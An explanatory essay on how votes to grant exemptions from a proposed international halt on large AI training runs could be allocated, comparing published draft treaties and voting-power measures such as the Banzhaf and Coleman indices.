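# Equal Votes or Votes by Computing Power: Deciding Exemptions from an International Halt on AI Training

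## What a vote on a training exemption decides

An international halt on AI training would be an agreement among states to forbid the largest training runs, the computing jobs that produce the most capable AI models. Some states would then ask for a training exemption, which is permission to carry out a run that the halt would otherwise forbid. The most likely applicants are the few states that host a frontier developer, meaning a company or state project able to train models at or near the most capable level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples. Most states host none, so the drafters of such an agreement have to decide whether Kenya or Uruguay should have the same vote on a request as the United States or China.

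No international halt on AI training is in force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes the efforts toward an agreement as "still in very early stages".

Governments talk about AI far more than they used to. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's 2026 debate, against five delegations four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). That September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, where the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump took a similar line with Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, accepting that AI's risks call for care but opposing curbs that would hold the technology back (IANS, *Trump opposes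 AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two countries have agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), which is much less than a halt. On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

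### The runs a halt would forbid

In a training run, a developer's chips repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the training data better. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A machine that performed a thousand trillion operations every second would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.

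*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for such agreements, found that most set their thresholds by training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and inspectors can find and count chips because they are physical goods from a small number of suppliers. The international proposals in the review set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models into its "systemic risk" class above 10^25 FLOP. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or to include later refinement and use of the model.

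These choices determine who has to ask for an exemption. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to use 10^22 FLOP to train a model that reads scans. It must apply and wait for a vote if the threshold is 10^21, but can start immediately if the threshold is 10^25.

Finke treats a halt as a cap on training compute, and loosening the halt as raising the cap. An exemption leaves the cap in place but lets one run exceed it. A higher cap helps every state with enough chips to use the extra room, whereas an exemption helps the applicant and perhaps nobody else. Models keep improving under a fixed cap through better data and algorithms, so many proposals call for revising the threshold regularly. A few also set an absolute ceiling (2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in Tolga Bilge's proposal), above which there would be no exemption requests to vote on.

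Requests for exemptions could differ widely. One might be for safety testing, where a laboratory has a method for keeping models under control and must train a larger model to find out whether the method still works. One condition that Finke considers for loosening a halt is that a system above a set level of capability produces no harmful output when paid testers attack it. If training that system would exceed the cap, the halt cannot end by that route unless the members first grant an exemption. This is a good argument for granting one, but the training run would produce a highly capable model whether or not the safety method works.

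A narrow medical model seems an easier case, though its danger would still be hard to assess. Its developer might want to predict how drugs bind to proteins, not build a system that can write software or run a company. Compute alone is a poor guide to the danger of such a model, and researchers call a compute threshold an "initial filter" for choosing what to examine more closely. Voters would want to know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. A high score on a biology test does not show that it could, a point that Scholefield and colleagues take from the researcher Luca Righetti. Voters would also need some assurance that the developer will train only the model it described.

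An applicant may also request an exemption for a large general-purpose training run, which is what the halt exists to stop. It may promise strict security and outside testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Other governments will also consider how the run would affect the AI race. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a single exempt run could double a lead of that size or wipe it out. The US government would therefore view the same request, with the same safeguards, quite differently depending on whether it came from California or Beijing.

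### Approving and blocking

In most places today, a developer may train a model unless a law or regulator stops it. A halt reverses this default, so a training run does not take place if the vote on an exemption fails or if nobody calls one.

Under this default, the power to block a request preserves the halt, while the power to approve one relaxes it. Finke makes a similar point about how an agreement ends. If a halt can end only after a particular state has joined a global AI project, that state gains considerable influence over keeping the halt in force. It can prolong the halt by staying out, but it cannot set up the global project by itself.

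The same goes for a veto, one member's power to defeat a proposal alone. A veto lets its holder deny a rival an exemption but not win one for itself. Suppose the United States and China each hold a veto and each wants a general-purpose run. Neither can get its run approved without the other's consent. They may block each other's runs, which is what a supporter of the halt would want. Or they may approve each other's requests, in which case the vetoes protect only the two states that hold them. The outcome depends on how much each government fears the other's run compared with how much it wants its own, and on whether other members' votes could block a deal.

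A state without a frontier developer will rarely have a large run of its own to propose, so the power to approve is worth less to it than to an applicant. It may still want some requests to succeed, especially the medical model. But on general-purpose runs, its vote is valuable because it can block a run or get something in return for allowing it. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that a few AI companies and their host governments control the brakes. An equal vote on exemptions would give every other state a share of that control, provided that those governments had first agreed to a halt.

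Refusing an exemption can also do harm, by delaying a treatment or holding up an experiment that would have shown how to end the halt safely. Finke warns that some actors may work to keep an agreement in place even after safe development becomes possible, just as companies will push to loosen it early. Still, a mistaken refusal is easier to repair than a mistaken approval, because members can grant a sound request the following year but cannot count on getting back every copy of a dangerous model.

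A refusal also may not be final. Finke recommends that states keep a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, at four months' notice. A powerful applicant that lost the vote could threaten to withdraw, and the other members would know this when they voted. How seriously they should take that threat is one of the harder questions about any of these voting rules.

### Who votes, and with what weight

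A voting rule involves three choices: who has a vote, how much each vote weighs, and what majority a request needs. These are easily confused, but a council limited to the most advanced states can still give every seat one vote, and a body open to the whole world can give some members a thousand times the weight of others, for instance in proportion to their computing power. Finke suggests that, if unanimity proves too hard, the parties could name a subset of signatories whose agreement is enough to move to the next phase, which is a choice about who votes. Whether an applicant may vote on its own request is another awkward question.

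States with frontier developers and states without them disagree mainly about who votes and with what weight. The required majority also matters, because it changes how much influence a given weight gives a state, sometimes drastically.

A member's voting power is how often its vote decides the result, and the usual measure is the Banzhaf index. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. The textbook section *Calculating Power* sets out the calculation in four steps. First, we list every combination of members large enough to pass a proposal. In each combination, we mark every member whose departure would make the proposal fail, and each mark counts as one deciding vote. We then count each member's marks. Finally, we divide that count by the total number of marks to get the index, which is the member's share of all the deciding votes.

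*Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) uses a famous example in which three voters hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Three combinations can pass it: 50 with 49, 50 with 1, and all three together. The voter with 50 is essential to every combination and so has three deciding votes. The other two each have one deciding vote, when paired with the voter with 50. Neither is essential when all three vote together, because the proposal would still pass if either one of them dropped out. This gives an index of 60%, 20% and 20%, so the voter with 1 vote has as much power as the voter with 49.

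Now make these voters states, and let the weights stand for their computing power. If the state with 50 votes wants an exemption, it needs one partner, and the tiny state will do as well as the big one. If the state with 49 wants an exemption, the tiny state is no use to it, since together they reach only 50. A small change in the threshold upsets all of this:

| Votes needed to pass | Power of the voter with 50 | Power of the voter with 49 | Power of the voter with 1 |
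|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 52 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At a threshold of 52, the smallest voter has a vote that can never change the outcome. At 100, the decision must be unanimous, so every voter has a veto regardless of its weight. Vote shares alone therefore do not show who has power over exemptions. Banzhaf originally criticized a similar case, the county board of Nassau County, New York. By his account of the board's rules, three of the six members together held 5 of the 30 votes and had no power at all.

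The index adds blocking and approving together, though the difference between them matters a great deal under a halt. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures of a member's power to prevent action and its power to initiate action, as Leech (2002) explains in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*. With the threshold back at 51, the voter with 50 can break up all three winning combinations by leaving, so its power to prevent action is 100%, and the largest state can veto any exemption. It still needs another voter's support to pass its own. By joining, it can turn three of the five losing combinations (nobody at all, each voter alone, and 49 with 1) into winning ones, so its power to initiate action is 60%. Each of the other two voters has 33% power to prevent action and 20% power to initiate it.

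The Banzhaf index gives every combination of voters the same chance, as if each member tossed a coin, and critics have shown that actual voting records give different results. Rivals in AI would certainly not vote at random on each other's training runs. If the state with 49 votes opposes everything that the state with 50 proposes, the state with 1 vote decides each of those requests by itself, whatever share the index gives it. From a case study of New York State, de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the standard index can produce results that many observers would find unfair, particularly when the threshold is fixed and the designers adjust the weights to reach a chosen division of power. They propose a modified Banzhaf index, but still prefer its basic approach to that of its main competitor, the Shapley–Shubik index, which considers the orders in which voters could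 join and counts how often each voter's arrival brings the total up to the threshold. In the three-voter example, the Shapley–Shubik index gives the largest voter 67% and each of the others 17%, so the voters with 49 votes and 1 vote are equal on that measure too.

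## Voting rules in the existing draft agreements

Three published drafts, all written by researchers, are specific enough to show who would grant or refuse a training exemption. Two would halt frontier training everywhere. The third would move it into a single international project and forbid member states to do it anywhere else. The drafts differ sharply on who should vote, even though closely linked researchers wrote two of them.

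### A council of fifteen

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, hosts *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft's main rule bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A new International Superintelligence Agency could authorize exemptions, which the draft calls "carveouts", for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

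Every party to the treaty has one vote in the agency's conference, which sets policy and adopts the budget. A 15-member Executive Council, not the conference, votes on exemptions. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with a fair spread across the world's regions. Each member has one vote, and the five permanent members do not have the veto they hold in the Security Council.

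An exemption needs two thirds of the council, which is ten votes if all fifteen members count, so six members can block it. The five permanent members cannot block one by themselves. The ten elected members can approve an exemption even if all five permanent members oppose it, but only if the ten are unanimous. The permanent members need the votes of five elected members to approve one.

A dispute between the United States and China is easier to imagine than one between the five permanent members and the ten elected ones. China and nine elected members could authorize a Chinese run against the votes of the other four permanent members. To block the run, the United States would need five other members on its side. If the two governments agreed to support each other's runs, which could undermine the halt, they would have only two of the ten votes they needed. Such a deal would therefore be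 much harder to strike under this rule than if each had a veto.

Coleman's measures show how much the two-thirds requirement favors refusal. Fifteen members can divide into supporters and opponents in 32,768 ways, and 4,944 of these have the ten or more supporters needed to pass a proposal. Any given member could defeat the proposal in 2,002 of those winning combinations by switching its vote, so its power to prevent action is 2,002 out of 4,944, or about 40%. It could also pass the proposal by switching its vote in 2,002 of the 27,824 losing combinations, so its power to initiate action is about 7%. With a simple majority of eight, both figures would be about 21%. Rivals would not vote at random, as these measures assume, but a state that mainly wants to be able to refuse still does better with the higher threshold.

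Kenya would first have to be elected to the council, though. If all 193 UN members joined, the 188 without a permanent seat would compete for ten seats, with five elected each year. Giving each country one term would take almost 38 years. Kenya would therefore have an equal vote on exemptions only occasionally. Between terms, it could only help elect the council's members, again with an equal vote. The permanent seats also have little to do with AI. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are essential to the supply of advanced chips, but they would have to stand for election too.

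The draft leaves open whether "two thirds" means two thirds of all fifteen council members or of those who vote. If all members count, a carve-out always needs ten votes. If only votes cast count, seven could be enough, because the council can meet with ten members present. Abstentions make the difference especially important, because a small state that dares not vote against an American request may abstain instead. A request with seven votes in favor, three against and five abstentions would pass if only votes cast count and fail if all members do. The clause on changing the training thresholds specifies "members present and voting". The carve-out clause omits those words, which suggests that it means two thirds of all fifteen, but a real treaty would have to settle the point.

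Ten votes may not be enough, because the carve-out clause also refers to activities that the Director-General, the agency's chief official, deems safe. The clause is loosely worded, so this condition might cover every carve-out or only the unnamed "other activities" at the end of the list. A general-purpose run could only qualify as one of these other activities, so it would need the Director-General's approval on either reading. This adds a technical judgment to the political one. But the council appoints the Director-General, and can recall that person, by the same two-thirds majority. Ten members determined to allow an unsafe run could replace a Director-General who objected, though they would have to do so openly, which might deter some of them.

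The council can also get around the ban by changing the training threshold itself, which takes only a simple majority if the agency's technical staff propose the change. That is eight votes when everyone votes and six at a meeting of ten. A coalition too small to exempt one supervised medical model could therefore raise the limit for every developer in the world. The clause seems to be meant for emergencies, since it lets the Director-General change a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk, though the change lapses unless the council approves it within thirty days. A simple majority makes sense for an urgent tightening, which six members could block under a two-thirds rule. The agreement could keep that rule for lowering the limit and require two thirds to raise it.

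Another clause requires a government that discovers a training run above the limit on its own territory to halt it. The run can resume only with the agency's approval. The clause sets no special majority for that approval, so a developer that started illegally might face an easier vote than one that asked first.

### Two governments, each with a veto

Yudkowsky and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a second draft, which later appeared in conference proceedings as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The team kept the book's training thresholds and list of carve-outs almost word for word but changed who makes the decisions.

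The new Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, they may remain its only members. The council acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, including authorizing carve-outs, and either government can veto the body's decisions.

The United States and China could each block an exempt run at two stages. First, the technical body authorizes the exemption, which stands unless either government vetoes it. Then American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run before training starts, so either government can stop it at this stage by not responding. MIRI requires this second approval for every run above the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which the ban begins.

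The If Anyone Builds It draft has much looser rules for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A developer reports the run to the agency and may go ahead if the agency has not responded after 30 days, though the agency can extend that period. A Kenyan hospital group that wanted to train a scan-reading model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would wait for the international agency under this draft and for the signatures of two foreign governments under the other.

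Kenya would have no vote in the MIRI version. The council may invite other parties to join its debates and show them sensitive information, and every signatory sends representatives to the division that updates the restrictions on AI research, but none of this gives them a say on a training run. They also could not change the arrangement later, because amendments need only the council's consensus. Under the book's draft, any party can defeat an amendment by refusing it, so any state could protect the voting rules it had signed up to.

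The team narrowed the council so drastically because, according to its notes on the draft, no agreement would be viable without the two leading powers. It expects both to have outsized influence over the restrictions whatever form the agreement takes. Other powerful states, including the remaining permanent members of the Security Council, would join only if it suited their security and economic interests. Rather than guess which of them should have a seat, the team left that decision to the negotiators.

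The team also wanted to avoid a strong central agency. In the book's draft, international staff do most of the checking. In the later draft, the United States and China each use their own inspectors and intelligence services to verify compliance, while the technical body coordinates. The team argues that this gives each government the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible, and that the technical body can still act quickly, subject to a veto.

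Early international organizations relied on unanimity because people believed that no one could impose a decision on a state against its will, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* by the research organization Forethought. The MIRI draft gives that protection to two states, and the others would have to accept decisions on which they had no vote.

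This is a good way to get Washington and Beijing to sign, since an American president could hardly accept a council in which China and nine elected members might authorize a Chinese run. It gives other states less reason to sign. A third state would accept limits on its own training and inspections of its data centers, and would have to trust two rivals to keep refusing each other, with no way to stop them if they traded approvals instead. The draft forbids work that materially advances toward superintelligence, but the council, which the same two governments control, rules on violations.

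Both drafts would make it hard for a state to leave after losing a vote. It must give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. Under the book's draft, it must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Under MIRI's, the council and the technical body have the same 12 months to make sure the state cannot pursue superintelligence. A government that left to carry out a forbidden training run would therefore lose the means to do so, if it complied. The United States might keep its chips instead. In that case, the drafts allow other parties to impose sanctions and, as a last resort, to launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities, though they would be reluctant to attack a nuclear power.

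### Votes in proportion to investment

Forethought's own proposal is a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project's working name is "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organization that the plan draws on.

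Members would stop training their own frontier models, while the project trained models perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise have built. Under the draft treaty text, a member that wanted a separate run above 10^27 FLOP would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks to ensure that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. That approval is a training exemption. Unlike a refusal under a halt, a refusal here protects the project's monopoly, and the monopoly's largest shareholder also has the most votes.

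The nine founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members vote in proportion to their equity, meaning their ownership share in the project. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 23% is for sale to later members, who could include China. The last 10% belongs to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models without permission. Half of this 10% is split equally among them and half by population. Companies can also buy equity, but it carries no votes.

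Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). This double majority is Forethought's main check on American power. However, the treaty text in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions.

The voting rule for an exemption therefore depends on whether it counts as a major or an ordinary decision. Forethought's list of major decisions includes choosing the company that builds the system, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and enforcing the project's agreements. It does not include approving a member's own training run. The list is open-ended, so the project could add such approvals, but as the text stands an exemption looks like an ordinary decision.

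| How the project treats an exemption | What the United States needs to approve it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | Nobody else | The United States only |
| Major decision, with the founders' test | Five other founders, and 14.7% of the votes from other members | The United States alone, any four founders, or holders of more than a third of the votes |
| Major decision, appendix text | 14.7% of the votes from other members | The United States alone, or holders of more than a third of the votes |

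If exemptions are ordinary decisions, the United States alone would decide them, giving it a Banzhaf index of 100%. It could approve an American company's run against the wishes of every other member, and refuse a Japanese run that all the others supported. If exemptions are major decisions, it could still refuse any run but would need other members' votes to approve one.

The plan also leaves the non-founders just short of the share needed to block a major decision. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, slightly more than two thirds, and all other countries combined hold 33%. The other countries therefore cannot stop a major decision unless at least one founder joins them.

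Sales to companies could even let the United States pass the two-thirds test alone. Companies' equity has no votes, so if they bought the whole 23%, countries would hold the remaining 77%, and the American 52% would become 67.5% of the votes. Only the founders' test would still restrain the United States, and the treaty text omits that test. Forethought describes the American share as 52% of the votes, which suggests that it did not intend this result. The drafters could prevent it by fixing vote shares separately from equity shares.

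If every UN member were in good standing, Kenya, for example, would receive about 0.06% of the equity, roughly 1/850 of the American holding. It would have no seat on the board of governors, which is open only to countries that account for more than 1% of the investment.

Forethought calls the choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI. It argues that the most likely alternative to the project is American domination, so giving the United States a majority concedes little that the others could have kept. A US majority also allows quick decisions. According to a footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, the argument assumes that the project cannot succeed without the United States and that the United States would not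 accept less influence. If it would accept less, the other founders would be giving up a majority unnecessarily. The author has since become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

The plan adds physical safeguards, perhaps because the votes are so lopsided. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers. Forethought admits that the United States might not accept the switches. They would also be little help against an exempt training run, because a member would conduct it outside the project, presumably on its own machines.

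### Proposals that leave the vote open

Other proposals specify what is banned more precisely than who may grant exemptions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four set compute thresholds, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need an exemption under the MIRI team's draft, but would require only licensing or monitoring under two of the other proposals. Andrea Miotti's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban development above an agreed compute threshold. It leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations, which would also have to settle the agency's voting rules.

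*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Haydn Belfield has proposed an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and describes all such international plans as conceptual or in early negotiation. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, Scholefield and colleagues propose giving an international network of AI safety institutes the power to pause development. Technical bodies would then make the decision instead of diplomats, though most states without a frontier developer may have no institute to represent them.

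*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more unusual approach, in which AI chips would themselves enforce an agreed set of rules and accept new ones as needs changed. An exemption would then be a change to those rules. The paper suggests that several major states should have to approve every rule, so that none of them could use the system for its own political ends. This resembles the MIRI team's pair of vetoes, except that more states would hold one, and it also leaves smaller states without a vote.

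No published draft appears to tie a state's votes directly to its compute capacity. Forethought's plan comes closest, since equity would pay for the project's chips and several founders would be included because of their role in the chip supply chain. But a country that hosted a tenth of the world's AI chips would still get only the votes its investment bought.

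## The argument over one vote per state

Under the published drafts, Kenya would at best occasionally have an equal vote on exemptions. Its diplomats could object by pointing to the danger to their own country and the applicants' interest in the result. They might also complain that the arrangement violates sovereign equality, the legal principle that states have equal standing whatever their size or power, but that argument is weaker and would probably fail legally.

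### What sovereign equality requires

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in *The Law of Nations* (1758) that a small republic is as fully sovereign as a powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. He concluded that whatever one nation may lawfully do, every other may do too. Vattel was writing about rights and duties, not votes, more than half a century before the first international organizations.

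Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organization on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". The same Charter gives every member one vote in the General Assembly, but only five have permanent seats and a veto in the Security Council. Its drafters saw no contradiction between sovereign equality and these unequal powers. The committee that worked on the article in San Francisco in 1945 listed equality before the law, the rights that come with full sovereignty, respect for a state's territory and independence, and a duty to honor international obligations as elements of sovereign equality, but did not list equal votes.

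In *The Principle of Sovereign Equality of States as a Basis for International Organization* (1944), the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen argued that equal states have the same capacity to hold rights and duties, but the rights and duties they actually hold may differ. Because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, a state can accept one that lets a majority overrule it, or that gives another state more votes, and remain equal in law.

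On this view, sovereign equality lets Kenya stay out of a halt whose voting rule it dislikes, but does not entitle it to any particular vote once it joins. Kenya may have little choice but to join, however, if the members refuse to sell chips to outsiders. Treaty law voids consent given under threat of force, but generally not consent given under economic pressure.

Unequal terms also have a long history. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the legal scholar Gerry Simpson distinguishes equality before a court, which states have mostly kept, from what he calls legislative equality, an equal say in making the law. He argues that since the Congress of Vienna in 1815, a few great powers have repeatedly held privileges that smaller states recognized in law, an arrangement he calls "legalised hegemony". The Security Council veto is the obvious modern example. Several smaller states opposed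 it at San Francisco but gave in when the great powers made clear there would be no UN without it. The United States and China could offer the same bargain over AI, and MIRI's pair of vetoes is a version of it. Simpson's history gives reason to expect that small states would sign, but it doesn't justify offering them such unequal terms.

### Who bears the risk and who judges the request

Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that frontier AI poses global risks that individual countries cannot contain (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). If he is right, a training run in California could kill Kenyans whose government had no chance to refuse it.

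Many democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that this principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. He proposes including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for most decisions means nearly the whole world. Giving Mongolians a vote on Uruguay's school budget looks absurd, but the proposal looks much more reasonable for a general-purpose training run, where one possible outcome is that people lose control of the system. The case of a narrow medical model is less clear, though if it could help someone make a pathogen, people everywhere would again qualify for a vote.

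However, Goodin's principle includes people rather than states, and it doesn't specify how much each vote should count. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it, which would make equal votes right only where the stakes are equal.

Suppose six states vote on whether to allow a training run. The applicant would gain 6 units, and each of the other five would lose 1. Under one vote per state, the request fails by five to one, although the gain is larger than the combined loss. If each state instead has one vote for each unit it stands to gain or lose, the request passes by 6 to 5. If each of the five would lose 2 units, it fails by 10 to 6. Weighting votes this way always picks the option with the larger total benefit, as long as every state votes in its own interest and the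 stakes are measured correctly.

Nobody can measure each state's stake in a training run. A bystander state's stake is the damage it might suffer multiplied by the chance of suffering it, and the members disagree about that chance. An applicant also has a strong incentive to exaggerate what it would gain. Even if all the members agreed that everyone would lose everything in a catastrophe, it would not follow that their votes should be equal. Counting lives would give India far more weight than Uruguay, whereas counting political communities, each of which would lose its whole existence, would give them the same weight. The argument from shared danger supports giving Kenya a vote, but giving it an *equal* vote also requires believing that states matter as communities and not only as collections of people.

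Another argument for equal votes is that nobody should judge their own case. The Permanent Court of International Justice applied that rule in 1925, when Britain and Turkey were disputing the border between Turkey and Iraq. The Council of the League of Nations had to decide unanimously, and the court advised that the votes of the two disputing states should not count toward unanimity. The same rule would stop the United States from voting on an exemption for an American training run. This conflicts with the principle of proportional stakes, because the applicant may well have more at stake than any other state and would have no vote.

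A body with weighted votes could also require the applicant to abstain. Even then, two states with frontier developers could trade approvals. States without developers have less reason to be lenient with an applicant in the hope of lenient treatment later. This is a good reason to give them enough votes to affect decisions, although it does not determine how many they should have.

Supporters of equal votes also expect states to comply more willingly with decisions they helped make. A halt needs the cooperation of states without developers, since any of them could host a foreign company's data center or let smuggled chips through its ports. It also needs trust among the states that do have developers. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters must work together to catch a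 stag, but a hunter who loses faith in the others will settle for a hare, which can be caught alone. The essay argues that maintaining trust requires verification and a witness whom all parties believe. States without laboratories might serve as such witnesses, but they could hardly do so if the rules shut them out.

Still, states do join and obey unequal agreements. About 190 states are parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five of them keep nuclear weapons and forbids the others to have any. In return, the others were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. Kenya would need a reason to comply with a halt, but it could be something other than a vote.

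### Objections to equal votes

One vote per state treats people very unequally. In 2005 the UN had 191 members. The 128 least populous, enough for a two-thirds majority, had about 8% of the world's people. The 64 least populous, enough to block such a majority, had just under 1%. A citizen of Tuvalu would have had more than 100,000 times the voting weight of a citizen of China.

These coalitions are unlikely, because Tuvalu, Djibouti and Liechtenstein have no particular reason to vote alike. The 1% figure is also less worrying under a halt, because blocking a request leaves the ban in place. The 8% figure is more worrying, because governments representing a small fraction of humanity could approve a training run that endangers everyone else. A higher threshold would make this harder without changing any state's voting weight.

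Critics can also say that states without developers would refuse too readily because they would lose little by it. The profits and military advantage from a run go mainly to the state that hosts it. But poorer countries also have something to lose from refusals. The IMF estimates that under the right conditions AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). That estimate covers AI in general, and refusing a single run would put only part of the gain at risk, perhaps none.

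The criticism is partly right, but host states have the opposite bias, toward approval, because they collect most of the gains from a run while everyone shares the danger. Their bias is the greater worry, since a mistaken refusal is usually easier to repair than a mistaken approval. An applicant could offer other countries a real share of the benefits to make them less inclined to refuse.

The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. A hundred and thirty governments might vote to refuse an American training run, and the United States could go ahead with it anyway. Newsday reported that the General Assembly approved the UN's scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The other members got their panel,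 which can work without American approval, but they could not halt American training just by outvoting the United States.

Weighted votes avoid this clash only when they let the powerful state win. No voting rule can restrain a government that will obey only decisions it likes. The rule matters for a government that dislikes a particular refusal but values the agreement more than the training run. Such a government might accept an occasional defeat but leave the agreement after five in a row. Equal votes would probably produce more of these defeats than weighted votes, so they pose some risk to the halt itself.

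### Rules that count people

Anyone who objects to one vote per state because populations differ could propose weighting votes by population instead. On 2005 figures, six states (China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan) would have held a majority of the votes. China and India together would have held 37%, enough to block anything that needed two thirds.

| State | One vote per state | By population | By square root of population | Schwartzberg's formula |
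|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.52% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| India | 0.52% | 16.8% | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| United States | 0.52% | 4.6% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Kenya | 0.52% | 0.53% | 0.81% | 0.35% |
| Tuvalu | 0.52% | 0.0002% | 0.01% | 0.17% |

Kenya's population was almost exactly the average for a UN member, so its share of the vote is nearly the same under population weights as under one vote per state. Population weights mainly reduce the shares of very small states and increase those of China and India. Because China hosts frontier developers, population is a strange choice for anyone who wants to strengthen the states that host none.

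Lionel Penrose, who invented the index now named after Banzhaf, proposed weights that rise with the square root of population. He wanted every citizen in the world to have the same chance of affecting the result through their own government. If a country's *N* voters choose between two options by tossing coins, the chance that one of them breaks a tie is about √(2/(π*N*)). Treating everyone as a voter, that was about 1 in 7,300 for Kenya's 33.8 million people in 2005 and 1 in 21,600 for 297.2 million Americans. An American had about a third of a Kenyan's chance of swinging the national decision, so the US delegation would need about three times Kenya's weight to make up for it. The United States had 8.8 times as many people, and the square root of 8.8 is about 3.

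A delegation's power must also match its weight, and how closely it does depends on the threshold for passing a decision. The mathematicians Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski calculated that a threshold of about 61.6% gives the closest match for the European Union's 27 members. Poland campaigned unsuccessfully for a square-root system in the EU in 2007, and no major international body uses one.

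People in the same country read the same news and support the same parties, so their votes are less independent than the coin tosses in Penrose's model, and close results in large countries are less common than it predicts. Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi (2004) studied actual elections and concluded that weights should rise with roughly the 0.9 power of the number of voters, which would give the United States about seven times Kenya's weight instead of three times. The model fits authoritarian states even less well. Their citizens have almost no chance of changing the government's vote, yet the formula gives their rulers the same weight as a democracy of the same size.

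The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed a mixed formula in *Revitalizing the United Nations* (2004). It averages a state's share of world population, its share of contributions to the UN budget and its share of UN membership, which is the same for every state. For the United States, this meant about 4.7% of population, 22% of the budget and 0.5% of membership, or 9.1% on average. The membership term gives even Tuvalu a small vote, and the budget term favors wealthy states. Budget shares can change a lot in twenty years. China now owes about 20% of the UN's regular budget, so the formula would give it roughly 12.5% of the vote, well ahead of the United States. Schwartzberg would count only money paid, so a government that fell behind on its dues would lose votes.

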